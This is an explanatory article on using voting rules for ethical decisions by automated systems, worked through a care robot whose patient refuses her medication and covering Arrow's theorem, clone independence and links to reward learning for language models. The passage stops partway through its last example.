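# Voting as a way for automated systems to make ethical decisions

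## What a vote decides in machine ethics

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make automated systems take ethical considerations into account when they act. These systems include self-driving cars, software that matches kidney donors with patients, and robots that help old people at home. They can face choices on which people disagree and for which their designers have no agreed principle to program in. One proposal is to settle such choices by vote. The system collects several answers, which may come from people, ethical theories or repeated runs of its own reasoning, and uses a fixed procedure to turn them into one action.

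Take a care robot that brings a patient her medication every morning. Today she refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal (A), notify her clinician (N) or remind her later (R).

The case is invented, but the literature contains similar ones. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated one from earlier work, the "Medication Dilemma". A resident puts off one reminder to take her medicine, acknowledges the next and still does not take it. If the robot reports this to a care worker, it protects her health but reduces her autonomy. If it only logs the missed dose, it respects her choice but leaves her health at risk. Another reminder partly protects both her health and her autonomy, but if the robot keeps reminding her, the effect is much the same as only logging the missed dose.

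### The parts of a vote

The options are the actions open to the robot, here A, N and R. A voter is any source of a ranking or a choice among the options, and need not be a person. Each voter submits a ballot, which is either a full ranking or just a first choice. For example, the ranking A > R > N means "accept, failing that remind, and notify only as a last resort". All the ballots together form the profile. A voting rule takes a profile and returns the winning option or options.

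Suppose five people who know the patient rank the options. Two write A > R > N, two write N > R > A, and the fifth writes R > N > A. Plurality, the most familiar voting rule, picks the option with the most first places. A and N have two each and R has one, so A and N tie. The robot cannot both accept the refusal and report it, so its designer also needs a way to break ties. If the fifth voter had put N first, N would have won three to two.

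Plurality ignores who cast which ballot. For such rules, the profile reduces to the share of voters who hold each possible ranking. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, call this an anonymous preference profile. Three options allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings, so six numbers describe the whole electorate. In the example, they are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and three zeros. The designer fixes the rule before the case comes up, which is part of its appeal. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, suggest that a designer can point to a rule's known properties to justify what the system did.

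The list of options deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. "Notify" could mean a call or a message, to any of three people, at any of four times of day. That makes 24 versions of N alone, which can be ranked in about 6 × 10²³ ways. Greene, Rossi and colleagues point out in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (2016) that elections usually have many voters and few candidates, while automated systems often face the reverse, with candidates that are combinations of features. Somebody therefore has to cut the list down to A, N and R before anyone votes. Voting cannot restore an option left out at this stage, such as asking the patient why she refused, even if it was the best one.

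### Who votes

The obvious voters are people, such as the patient's family, nurses, other patients and the general public. A robot cannot practically poll them every time a patient refuses medication. Designers can instead learn a model of each person's preferences from past answers and use the models' predictions as votes, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for self-driving cars with answers from 1.3 million people.

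Ethical theories can be voters too. Three families of theory are common in machine ethics. Deontological theories treat morality as a system of rights and duties, consequentialist theories require an agent to bring about the best overall consequences, and virtue theories start from the dispositions of a good character. Someone has to work out how each theory ranks the options in a given case. A duty to respect a competent refusal plausibly gives A > R > N, since a reminder intrudes less than a report to a third party. A calculation of costs and benefits gives N > R > A if the pill prevents strokes, and may well put A first if the pill is a vitamin.

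Theories can also be combined without a vote. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes a system that pools the outputs of models based on several theories by "maximizing expected choiceworthiness". In general, this method scores each option under each theory, multiplies each score by the designer's credence in that theory (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), and adds up the results for each option. The scores must be comparable across theories, whereas a vote can use only each theory's ranking of the options.

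The last kind of voter is a run of a language model, a system trained to produce text. These models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. A designer could describe the refusal to one model ten times and count each answer as a vote, getting, for example, six for N, three for R and one for A.

A voting rule counts all these ballots the same way, but the reasons for disagreement differ. Nurses and relatives may disagree because they hold different values. A split between ethical theories reflects the designer's uncertainty about which theory is right. Ten runs of one model are ten samples from a single system, so a result of six out of ten for N may depend more on the wording of the question than on the patient. A designer should therefore know whether the vote is meant to find out what a group wants, hedge between theories or check for noise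 in a model's answers.

### A rule that settles the case, and reasons that do not

In one version of the case, the pill is a blood thinner, and the clinician has left a standing instruction to be notified the same morning if the patient refuses it. The robot has a record of which pill it brought and of her refusal, so it must notify the clinician (N). This is a deterministic setting, one in which stated rules and known facts already determine a single action.

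Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson describe a similar case in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). A patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for his autonomy favours pouring it, and the duty to prevent harm favours refusing. But if his doctor has told the robot to contact her when he starts to drink heavily, the robot contacts her and does not pour.

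A vote adds little when an instruction already covers the case. Five votes for N would change nothing, and a majority for A would contradict the instruction. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore reserve their vote for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not dictate an answer.

But rules settle fewer cases than they seem to. Greene and colleagues note that applying rules strictly may produce an unacceptable result, and that rules may not cover a case because their makers did not foresee it. The clinician's instruction, for example, covers a refusal but not a patient who swallows half the dose. Some designers also do not treat their own rules as final. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their robot a rule that requires a report when a resident acknowledges a reminder but skips the medicine. The robot may bend this rule only if doing so fits its preset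 "character" (how much it favours autonomy, well-being and risk) and is supported by a store of expert judgments on similar cases. The reporting rule and the facts therefore no longer determine the action on their own.

The other version of the case has no standing instruction. The patient is lucid, does not want the pill and asks the robot to tell nobody. Missing the dose raises her risk of a stroke. She mentions that she usually feels better after lunch. Her refusal supports A, the stroke risk supports N, and the remark about lunch supports R.

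Each of these facts is a normative reason, meaning that it counts for or against an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons from motivating ones, the reasons for which someone acts. If a nurse reports the refusal because the patient annoys her, that is her motivating reason, but it does not justify the report.

Other considerations can defeat reasons, unlike strict rules. A defeater either outweighs a reason or removes its force in the case at hand. If the robot measures dangerously high blood pressure, the danger may outweigh the patient's wish for privacy, but her wish still counts, so the robot might tell the clinician and not the family. If the robot instead learns that the clinician cancelled the prescription last night, a missed dose does no harm, so the reason to notify no longer applies.

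Computer scientists who want a machine to reason this way often borrow a formalism from the philosopher John Horty. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a "default theory" as a set of facts, a set of default rules of the form "if X, then Y", and a priority order among those rules. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) treats the premise X as the reason. The priority order is partial, so it may leave some pairs of rules unranked. In the second version of the care-robot case, "if she refuses, accept it" and "if harm is foreseeable, report it" both apply, and nobody has ranked one above the other.

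*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but harsher case. GRACE is a design that keeps a system's moral reasoning in a separate module, and the paper applies it to an imaginary AI therapist. At first the module has two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that she is going to the park to hurt herself. The module requires the system to protect her location, and the system does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm, so the module gains a third rule, to report such harms, which ranks above privacy. The system then receives a message with the same threat and a plea not to intervene. The rules on patients' wishes and foreseeable harm both outrank privacy, but neither outranks the other, so the module returns both "report"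 and "do not intervene" as permissible.

At this point, Jahn and colleagues leave the choice to the part of the system that pursues the therapeutic goal, which may estimate how real the danger is and how likely an intervention is to succeed. A vote is another way to make the choice, though whether it is suitable is disputed. Adding one more priority would certainly settle it. If the hospital ranked foreseeable serious harm above a patient's wishes, N would follow in the care-robot case as surely as it did from the clinician's instruction. The two versions therefore differ in whether the existing rules, reasons and rankings single out one action, rather than in whether the system uses rules or reasons.

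### Two meanings of "deterministic"

The word "deterministic" can cause confusion here because computer scientists also use it for any procedure that always gives the same output for the same input. Most voting rules are deterministic in that sense. Plurality, for example, returns A and N every time it is run on the five ballots above. A designer can therefore apply a deterministic rule in a setting that is not deterministic without contradiction. Someone who objects that a vote would make the robot unpredictable has usually confused the two meanings.

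Chance can still enter the procedure, most easily through ties. Suppose there are only two options, A and N, and two voters split, one for each. Suppose also that the rule treats voters alike and options alike. Swapping the labels A and N on both ballots still leaves one ballot for each option, so a rule that returned A alone would also have to return N alone, which is impossible. The rule therefore has to return both. To get a single action, the designer must favour an option (when in doubt, notify), favour a voter (the patient's own ballot decides) or toss a coin. Only the coin toss makes the procedure random. Some voting rules use a lottery by design, not just to break ties.

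When the votes come from a language model, even a deterministic voting rule may pick different winners for the same case, because the model's answers can vary between runs. Ten runs may produce four answers for N, and another ten may produce seven.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of voting on ethical choices is usually traced to two short position papers, both more tentative than their reputation suggests. Greene and colleagues were thinking of groups of machines and people that have to reach decisions together. They were wary of simply adding up preferences, since the result may respect no ethical principle, and wanted a "fusion" of values, ethics and preferences, with basic prohibitions as hard constraints. They still expected voting theory to help, and called for work on adapting voting rules, which elect a winner from voters' preferences, to collective decisions with ethical constraints.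 Elsewhere in the paper they sketched a design based on brain research, which they offered as "just one example strategy". Asked whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five, people seem to produce a rule-based answer and a cost-benefit answer, and then judge which to trust. Similarly, some software agents in a group might apply simple rules while others estimate costs and benefits, and a weighting of their responses would determine what the group does. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 survey of the field by Yu, Shen and colleagues, combined this sketch with the voting theory, describing agents that judge by different ethical theories and multi-agent voting methods that combine their preferences.

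In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) write mostly about game theory and machine learning, and mention voting in a parenthesis. They observe that people disagree about which factors matter morally, and even more about which matters most. For example, some think it is wrong to lie to protect a relative, while others think it is a duty. A system could adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or let models of many people's values "vote over the relevant alternatives". They add that a combined view may be morally better than any one person's because individual mistakes cancel out. But a vote will preserve a mistake that most voters share, such as underestimating how lucid old patients are.

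Noothigattu and colleagues connected the two papers and stated the motive. In their view, the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is the lack of a formal specification of the true ethical principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries. Earlier work on fairness in machine learning had fallen back on whatever approximation society agrees upon. They ask how society can agree when ethicists cannot, and answer that it doesn't have to, because a system can aggregate people's opinions even if people still disagree.

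Both position papers leave the choice of voting rule open. This choice matters because different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. On the five ballots above, plurality produces a tie between A and N and eliminates R, the only option that no voter ranked last.

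## Choosing a voting rule

On the five ballots about the refused pill, R would have beaten both A and N by three to two in head-to-head votes. The plurality result does not reflect this because it counts only first choices. Other rules use more information about voters' preferences, and they often pick different winners from the same ballots.

### Six rules and nine voters

Suppose the hospital consults nine people about the lucid patient. Four rank A > N > R. They would respect her refusal but, if the robot must act, would rather it report than keep trying. Three rank R > N > A because they want the robot to keep trying, with the clinician as the fallback. The last two rank N > R > A.

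Under plurality, A gets four votes, R gets three and N gets two, so the robot accepts the refusal, even though five of the nine voters rank that option last.

Plurality with runoff adds a second round between the two leading options if no option gets more than half of the first-place votes. Voters either vote again or submit rankings at the start, which the designer uses to work out the second-round result. Here N drops out, and both of its supporters prefer R to A, so R wins by five to four.

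In approval voting, each voter marks every option she finds acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. A ranking does not show which options a voter finds acceptable, so the nine rankings do not determine the winner. If everybody approves only a first choice, A wins as it did under plurality. If everybody approves two options, N wins with nine approvals to R's five and A's four. If only the two supporters of N approve a second option, R wins with five approvals to A's four and N's two. All nine people vote sincerely in each case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, theorists disagree about whether this flexibility is a virtue or a vice.

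The Borda count needs a full ranking. With k options, a first place is worth k − 1 points, a second place k − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. N wins with 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 points, even though it has the fewest first places. A gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, and R gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

Copeland's rule compares the options two at a time by majority and picks the one that wins the most contests. It needs rankings, or at least each voter's preference on every pair. N beats A by five to four and R by six to three, and R beats A by five to four, so N has two wins, R has one and A has none. An option that beats every other option head to head, as N does here, is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who advocated pairwise majority voting in 1785. An option that loses every contest, as plurality's choice, A, does here, is called a Condorcet loser.

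Kemeny's rule is one of the rules that Fioravanti and colleagues consider for automated systems. For each possible ranking of the options, the designer counts how often a voter disagrees with it about a pair of options. The top option in the ranking with the fewest disagreements wins. N > R > A has three disagreements over N and R, four over N and A, and four over R and A, which makes 11. The runner-up, N > A > R, has 12, so Kemeny also picks N. Three options are quick to check this way, but nobody could check every ranking of the 24 versions of "notify".

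### A majority favourite that loses

Borda and Copeland agree on the nine ballots, but they can disagree even with only five voters. Suppose three voters rank A > N > R and two rank N > R > A. A is the first choice of a majority, so plurality, Copeland and Kemeny all pick it, and a runoff is unnecessary. Borda gives N 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and A 3 × 2 = 6, so the robot notifies the clinician although three of the five voters prefer A.

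Borda's defenders can reply that nobody ranks N last, while two voters rank A last. This matters somewhat in an ethical choice, since those two may regard A as abandoning the patient. But we can't tell this from the rankings. Borda treats every step down a ranking as the same size, though the three supporters of A may think N is almost as bad as R.

People have disagreed about whether Condorcet's rule or Borda's is better since the two were proposed. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 voters choose among four candidates. C beats B by 11 to 10 and also beats the other two, so C is the Condorcet winner. But B has 44 Borda points to C's 38, mainly because all 21 voters prefer B to D and only 14 prefer C to D. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams would elect C in such cases, while Donald Saari and Michael Dummett would elect B.

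### Majorities that go in a circle

A Condorcet winner may not exist. If three voters have the rankings A > N > R, N > R > A and R > A > N, then A beats N, N beats R, and R beats A, each by two to one. The majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

Plurality gives each option one vote here, Borda gives each three points and Copeland gives each one win. Under Kemeny, three rankings tie for the fewest disagreements, with four each, and each has a different option on top. The runoff has no top two to advance, and a tie-break that removes one option also decides which of the others wins. Symmetry forces these ties, as it did with the two voters who split between A and N. Replacing each option with the next one in the cycle leaves the same set of ballots, so a rule that treats voters alike and options alike has to return all three. Approval can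 avoid the tie because voters with the same rankings can approve different numbers of options. If only the second voter approves two options, R wins.

Most cycles are less symmetrical. Suppose five of eleven voters rank the options A > N > R, four rank them N > R > A and two rank them R > A > N. A beats N by 7 to 4, N beats R by 9 to 2, and R beats A by 6 to 5.

| Rule | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
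| Plurality | A 5, N 4, R 2 | A |
| Runoff | A beats N by 7 to 4 | A |
| Approval, if everyone approves two | N 9, A 7, R 6 | N |
| Borda | N 13, A 12, R 8 | N |
| Copeland | One win each | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | 12 disagreements with A > N > R | A |

Kemeny in effect overrides the narrowest majority, the six to five for R over A. Copeland ignores margins, so it cannot break the cycle.

With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a majority cycle. If every profile is equally likely, that share grows with the number of voters and options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. But even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer, and people who know the same patient will rarely rank the options at random.

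### Majority rule for two options

Since voting rules can give different results from the same ballots, theorists often list conditions that a good rule should meet and ask which rules meet them. Two such conditions, anonymity and neutrality, have already appeared in the argument about ties. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots. Neutrality means that if two options trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result. All six rules satisfy both conditions until the designer adds a tie-break.

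In 1952, Kenneth May proved that when there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is winning or tied and some voters switch to it, it must then win outright.

To prove this, suppose five voters choose between A and N. Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option matters. Assume some rule does not pick A when A leads by three to two. By neutrality, it also does not pick N when N leads by three to two, so it returns A or a tie. If one supporter of N then switches to A, A leads by three to two, and positive responsiveness requires A to win, which contradicts the assumption. Further switches to A extend the result to larger leads. With an even number of voters, an equal split must be a tie, and one voter switching sides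 breaks the tie.

When there are two options, plurality, runoff, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all reduce to majority rule. A designer who wants a different rule has to reject one of May's conditions, and there can be good ethical reasons to do so. For example, a hospital might let the robot report a lucid patient only if two thirds of the voters agree. This rule breaks neutrality by making privacy the default, just as the presumption of innocence makes acquittal the default in a jury trial.

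Anonymity is also questionable, because the patient has more at stake than anyone else. Suppose choosing A over N would give her 5 more units of well-being, while choosing N over A would give each of four nurses 1 more. A majority vote would choose N, for a total gain of 4, although A would give a gain of 5. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that a weighted majority vote maximises the total if each voter's weight is proportional to her stake, but using this result requires someone to measure the stakes.

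### Arrow's theorem for three or more

With three or more options, Pareto efficiency also becomes important. It requires that an option not win if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Approval voting can violate this. If all voters rank A > N > R and approve their top two, A and N tie, so N could win the tie-break even though everyone prefers A.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Borda violates it. If the two supporters of N in the five-voter case change their ballots from N > R > A to N > A > R, A overtakes N by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed how she ranks A against N. Plurality violates it too. If the three supporters of R among the nine voters move N to the top of their ballots, N overtakes A by five votes to four, again without any change in how anyone ranks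 the two. Under rules with this weakness, adding a duplicate option can change the result, and voters can have a reason to vote strategically.

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could avoid such trouble. His theorem applies to rules that take rankings from a finite number of voters, with ties allowed, and produce a collective ranking. If there are at least two voters and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

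- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycle, though it may contain ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as above.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else prefers.

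Arrow's theorem includes a non-dictatorship condition, which says that no single voter's preferences may always become the group's. This is much weaker than anonymity, which requires treating all voters alike, so the theorem rules out many voting rules. It does not require neutrality, the equal treatment of options. Head-to-head majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

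A common version of the proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive for A over N if the collective ranking puts A above N whenever all the members do and everyone else ranks N above A. A coalition that is decisive for one pair can also determine the ranking of others. Suppose the members rank A > N > R, while everyone else puts N first and ranks A and R in either order. The collective ranking puts A above N because the coalition is decisive, and N above R by weak Pareto because every voter does. It must therefore put A above R. By independence, this result depends only on how voters rank A and R, and voters outside the coalition could have ranked them either way. The coalition can therefore put A above R regardless of how everyone else votes. Similar steps extend this power to every pair.

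A Condorcet cycle then shows that any decisive coalition of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive one. Suppose the coalition is split into two parts. The first part ranks A > N > R, the second ranks N > R > A, and everyone outside ranks R > A > N. Both parts put N above R, so the collective ranking does too. If the collective ranking also puts N above A, the second part has prevailed alone, because only its members rank N above A. Otherwise, A is at least level with N and therefore above R, and the first part has prevailed alone, because only its members rank A above R. Either way, one part is decisive by itself. All voters together are decisive, by weak Pareto, and their number is finite, so repeated splitting ends with a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

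### Ways around the theorem

The theorem does not make voting useless. It tells a designer that something has to give, and the options are fairly well mapped.

One way to rule out majority cycles is to assume that voters hold only certain kinds of ranking. Suppose everyone judges the robot's actions only by how far they intrude on the patient, from A through R to N. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on this line and likes options less the further they lie from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majorities never cycle, and the median voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. With three options, a cycle is impossible because the middle option on the line is never anyone's last choice, whereas in a Condorcet cycle each option comes last on at least one ballot.

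But this solution works only if voters judge the options on a single scale. The largest group among the nine voters ranks A > N > R, which puts R, the middle option on the intrusion scale, last, because these voters care about nagging as well as privacy. The nine ballots are single-peaked on a different scale, A–N–R, which could be read as how hard the robot itself presses the patient. The median voter on that scale favours N, the Condorcet winner. A designer cannot count on finding such a scale in the next case.

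A learned model of voters can restrict preferences without anyone intending it. Fioravanti and colleagues study models that give each option an independent random utility from a standard family of distributions, such as the normal. They prove that majorities then never cycle, and that Borda, Kemeny and several other rules all pick the same option. The choice of rule therefore hardly matters for a system built on such a model. But this agreement comes from the model, and the rules may disagree when applied to the actual preferences of the people it represents. No model of this kind could reproduce the nine ballots, for example. Because N beats A head to head, N would need at least as many first places as A under the model, but N has two and A has four.

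The philosopher Susan Hurley made a related argument about moral criteria, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). A person might rank the same options in many ways, but a moral criterion can rank them in only one, so a procedure for weighing such criteria need not handle every possible combination of rankings. Her argument is relevant to systems whose voters are ethical theories. It is of limited help to a designer who must choose one rule for many cases, because the same theory can rank the options differently from case to case.

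Another way to avoid a cycle is to have voters score the options instead of only ranking them. Suppose the three voters in the cycle score the options from 0 to 10. The first gives A 10, N 4 and R 0, the second gives N 10, R 5 and A 0, and the third gives R 10, A 8 and N 0. The totals are 18 for A, 15 for R and 14 for N, so A wins. But if the first voter halves her scores to 5, 2 and 0, R wins with 15 points to A's 13 and N's 12, even though her ranking and the relative gaps between her scores haven't changed. Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still applies to numerical scores unless one voter's scores can be compared with another's, and Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless.

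Voters can also grade each option in words, such as good, acceptable or bad, and the option with the best median grade wins. For an odd number of voters, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Approval voting is the simplest related method, with only two grades. Grading works only if voters mean much the same thing by "acceptable". If their thresholds may be very different, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and Michael Morreau has shown that a close relative of Arrow's theorem then applies. Even with grades, the winner can depend on the voting rule. In one example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates. One candidate has the highest mean grade, another has the highest median, and the third wins the head-to-head contests.

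The remaining option is to keep plain rankings, accept every profile and give up another condition. Most familiar rules give up independence. Giving up ordering leaves the majority cycle in place, so the result depends on the order of comparisons. The robot ends up with R if it first compares A with N and then the winner with R, but with A if it starts with N and R. A weaker version of ordering would require consistency only among strict preferences. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the other conditions then force an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they agree and can each veto a preference against their own.

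Without weak Pareto, a rule could ignore the ballots and always rank the options in one fixed order, which would make the vote pointless. Still, there is reason to doubt the condition, because voters can agree on a ranking while holding incompatible beliefs. Two nurses may both prefer N to A, one because she thinks the dose is too high and the other because she thinks it is too low. Their agreement is weak evidence that the robot should notify the clinician.

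Sen found a deeper conflict, between weak Pareto and individual rights. He was concerned with how a planner should evaluate states of society, but the same conflict can arise here. Suppose the patient alone decides between A and R, since she would be nagged, and the clinician alone decides between R and N, since she would take the call. The patient ranks N > A > R and the clinician ranks R > N > A. The patient's right then puts A above R, the clinician's right puts R above N, and their unanimous preference puts N above A, which is a cycle with only two people.

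Dictatorship, a voting rule that lets one voter decide everything, is widely rejected in politics but may be acceptable for some ethical decisions. For example, many people would say that a competent patient should decide which medicine she takes, and that the hospital should not put the question to a vote.

### Which rule for an ethical choice

No theorem determines which rule is best, so the choice depends on what the vote is supposed to achieve. If voters give only their first choice, as in a brief poll or a single answer from a language model, plurality is the natural rule. However, it can select an action that most voters consider the worst available, which is a serious fault when some outcomes are grave. A runoff removes part of that danger because a Condorcet loser cannot win the second round. But a runoff can also eliminate a compromise that nobody ranks last, as it did with N.

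Approval voting suits voters who judge actions by whether they are permissible. Many moral views separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones but provide little basis for ranking the actions within each group. A relative who cannot honestly rank N against R may still be sure that either would be acceptable. A designer who uses approval voting should ask in plain words which actions are acceptable, since the result depends on where voters draw the line.

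The Borda count favours broadly tolerable options, which helps if the aim is to avoid options that any sizeable group finds abhorrent. But it is a poor choice when the list of options is arbitrary, as a robot's list often is.

Copeland's rule gives the most direct justification. If someone asks why the robot did not take a different action, the hospital can reply that more voters preferred the action it took. This reply works only if there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head. Copeland's rule also treats a majority of one the same as unanimity. Kemeny's rule takes margins into account. It also produces a full ranking, which gives the robot a fallback. On the nine ballots, if the clinician's line is down, the robot moves on to R. However, Kemeny's rule is harder to explain to a family and hard to compute for long lists of options.

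Ties also need to be broken ethically. A coin toss is fair between options of similar weight. When one action is harder to undo, it is better to choose the one that keeps the others open. The robot can remind the patient after lunch and still notify the clinician later, but it cannot take back a report. This tie-break favours R, so it is not neutral, which is fine if the hospital says so in advance.

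The robot could also hand the decision to a human, and the result depends on where the designer puts that option. One way is to add it to the ballot as a fourth option, D. Suppose all nine voters place D second and otherwise keep their order. D has no first places, so plurality still picks A and the runoff still picks R. Borda gives D 18 points, ahead of N with 13, A with 12 and R with 11. D also beats A by five to four, R by six to three and N by seven to two, so Copeland and Kemeny pick it too. With votes like these, plurality would never hand the decision to a human, but Copeland always would, even if the designer chose it so that the robot would act on the Condorcet winner.

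The alternative is to build deferral into the rule, so that the robot acts only if the winner gets at least some share of the votes against every rival, for example two thirds. On the original nine ballots, N gets six votes against R, which is enough, but falls short against A, so the robot asks the nurse on duty. Such a threshold violates positive responsiveness, because a voter can switch to the leading option without changing the outcome. That seems a small loss when the vote is close and a person is available. But until the nurse replies, the patient goes without her pill, so deferral has the same effect as A during that time.

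## Testing the rule when options, voters or ballots change

A designer can test a voting rule before a robot uses it by taking a set of ballots, making a change that should have a predictable effect (or none), and running the rule again. Every familiar rule fails at least one such test for some set of ballots, so the designer has to decide which failures are tolerable.

### Listing an option twice

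Suppose three voters prefer A to N and two prefer N to A. With only these two options, Borda gives A three points and N two, so A wins. The software that lists the options then splits N into "notify by phone" and "notify by message", and every voter ranks the message just below the phone call. The phone call now gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points and A gets 3 × 2 = 6, so the robot phones the clinician, even though no voter has changed her mind about whether to notify. The phone call gained a point on all five ballots for beating the message, while A gained one on only three.

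Under plurality, duplicating an option hurts it instead, because its supporters split their votes. Suppose N leads A by four votes to three. If N is replaced by a phone version and a message version, and two of its supporters vote for each, A wins with three votes.

Options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test called independence of clones, which requires that adding a clone not change whether one of the clones wins or whether any given other option wins. Most well-known voting rules fail this test, as Delemazure (2026) notes in *Independence of Approximate Clones*.

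Copeland and Kemeny are among the rules that fail. In the eleven-voter cycle of the previous section, A beats N by 7 to 4, N beats R by 9 to 2 and R beats A by 6 to 5, so Copeland returns a three-way tie. If N is split into a phone call and a message, A and the phone call have two wins each, and R drops out of the tie. On the original ballots, Kemeny picks A. If R, the reminder, is instead split into four times of day, which every voter lists together and in the same order, then ranking A first, N second and the reminders last produces 4 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 36 disagreements. Ranking N first, then the reminders, then A produces 7 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 35, so Kemeny switches to N.

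Three rules pass:

- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, passes its ballots to the next choice on each, and repeats until one option is left.
- Ranked Pairs takes the head-to-head results from the widest majority to the narrowest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. In the eleven-voter case it accepts N over R and A over N, rejects R over A, and picks A however many reminders the list contains.
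- Schulze's rule compares chains of victories, each only as strong as its narrowest margin. A reaches R through N with a margin of 3, R reaches A directly with a margin of 1, and A wins again.

Instant runoff and the two-round runoff are the same rule with three options but can differ with four. Suppose seven of eighteen voters put N (notifying) first, six put A first, and five rank R > N > A. N wins the second round by twelve to six. Now suppose N is split into two versions, with four of its supporters preferring a phone call and three a message. The two-round runoff sends A and R to the final and eliminates both versions of N. Instant runoff removes the message first, which gives the phone call seven votes. It then removes R, and the phone call wins by twelve to six. The *Single-winner Voting Method Comparison Chart* from FairVote, an American campaign group, also marks the two-round version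 as failing and instant runoff as passing. It gives approval voting a mixed mark. Under approval voting, a copy does no harm if everyone who approves of notifying approves both versions, but it can if voters limit themselves to approving, say, two options.

Duplicates are a bigger problem when software writes the options. Political parties rarely nominate the same candidate twice, but a language model listing possible actions can often repeat one in different words. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes near-copies as a structural feature of generated language. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) adds that people can easily copy an answer, or an entire model, and change it slightly. For such reasons, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats independence of clones as one of the voting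 properties most relevant to AI.

The issue already affects how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm fits a numerical reward to each answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that the standard algorithm ranks answers by average win rate, which is closely related to the Borda count. In the five-voter case, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each version of N, so its average is 60%. The phone call wins 40% against A and 100% against the message, an average of 70%, so it ranks first, as it did under Borda.

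Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies of answers can significantly change the rewards this algorithm learns. Their remedy gives an answer less weight the more it resembles other answers. In a small test using generated answers to one prompt, with language models in place of human judges, added copies changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones, which agrees with the proof. A designer could apply the same idea by merging similar options before the vote, but this requires a good measure of similarity, because options such as "tell her doctor" and "tell her daughter" differ by only one word, yet perhaps only one of them would breach her confidence.

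Delemazure examined 2,581 real votes in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's opinions. Two statements are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. At least one such pair appeared in 36.5% of the votes, compared with 17.3% for random ballots. Some of this difference reflects agreement among the voters, since any two neighbouring options are clones if everyone submits the same ranking. When exactly one voter separated two statements, removing one of the pair left the result unchanged in 85% of cases under instant runoff and 83% under Ranked Pairs, compared with 73% under plurality and 71% under Borda.

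Rules that pass the test for perfect clones also do better with near-clones, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose 100 voters rank A > R > N, 100 rank N > R > A, and one ranks A > N > R. R and N are perfect clones, and A and R are near-clones because only one of the 201 voters ranks another option between them. If near-clones had to be interchangeable, R should win when A wins and drops out, but N beats R by 101 to 100. If R or N wins and drops out, the other should win, but A beats it by the same margin. Any rule that follows the majority between two options therefore can't always treat near-clones as interchangeable.

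The example also shows that clones need not be similar. A voter who places R between A and N puts it next to both, although reminding the patient and reporting her are very different actions.

### Deleting options that lose

The opposite test removes options that did not win, and the winner should stay the same. Noothigattu and colleagues call this stability. If at least one of the original winners is still on the shortened list, the new winners should be exactly the original winners that remain.

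Their example of a failure has five options, which in the robot's case could be three reminders (after lunch, mid-afternoon and evening) and two notifications (phone and message). Half the voters prefer any reminder to any notification, and the other half prefer the reverse. Everyone prefers an earlier reminder to a later one and the phone to a message. With one voter from each half, the Borda points are:

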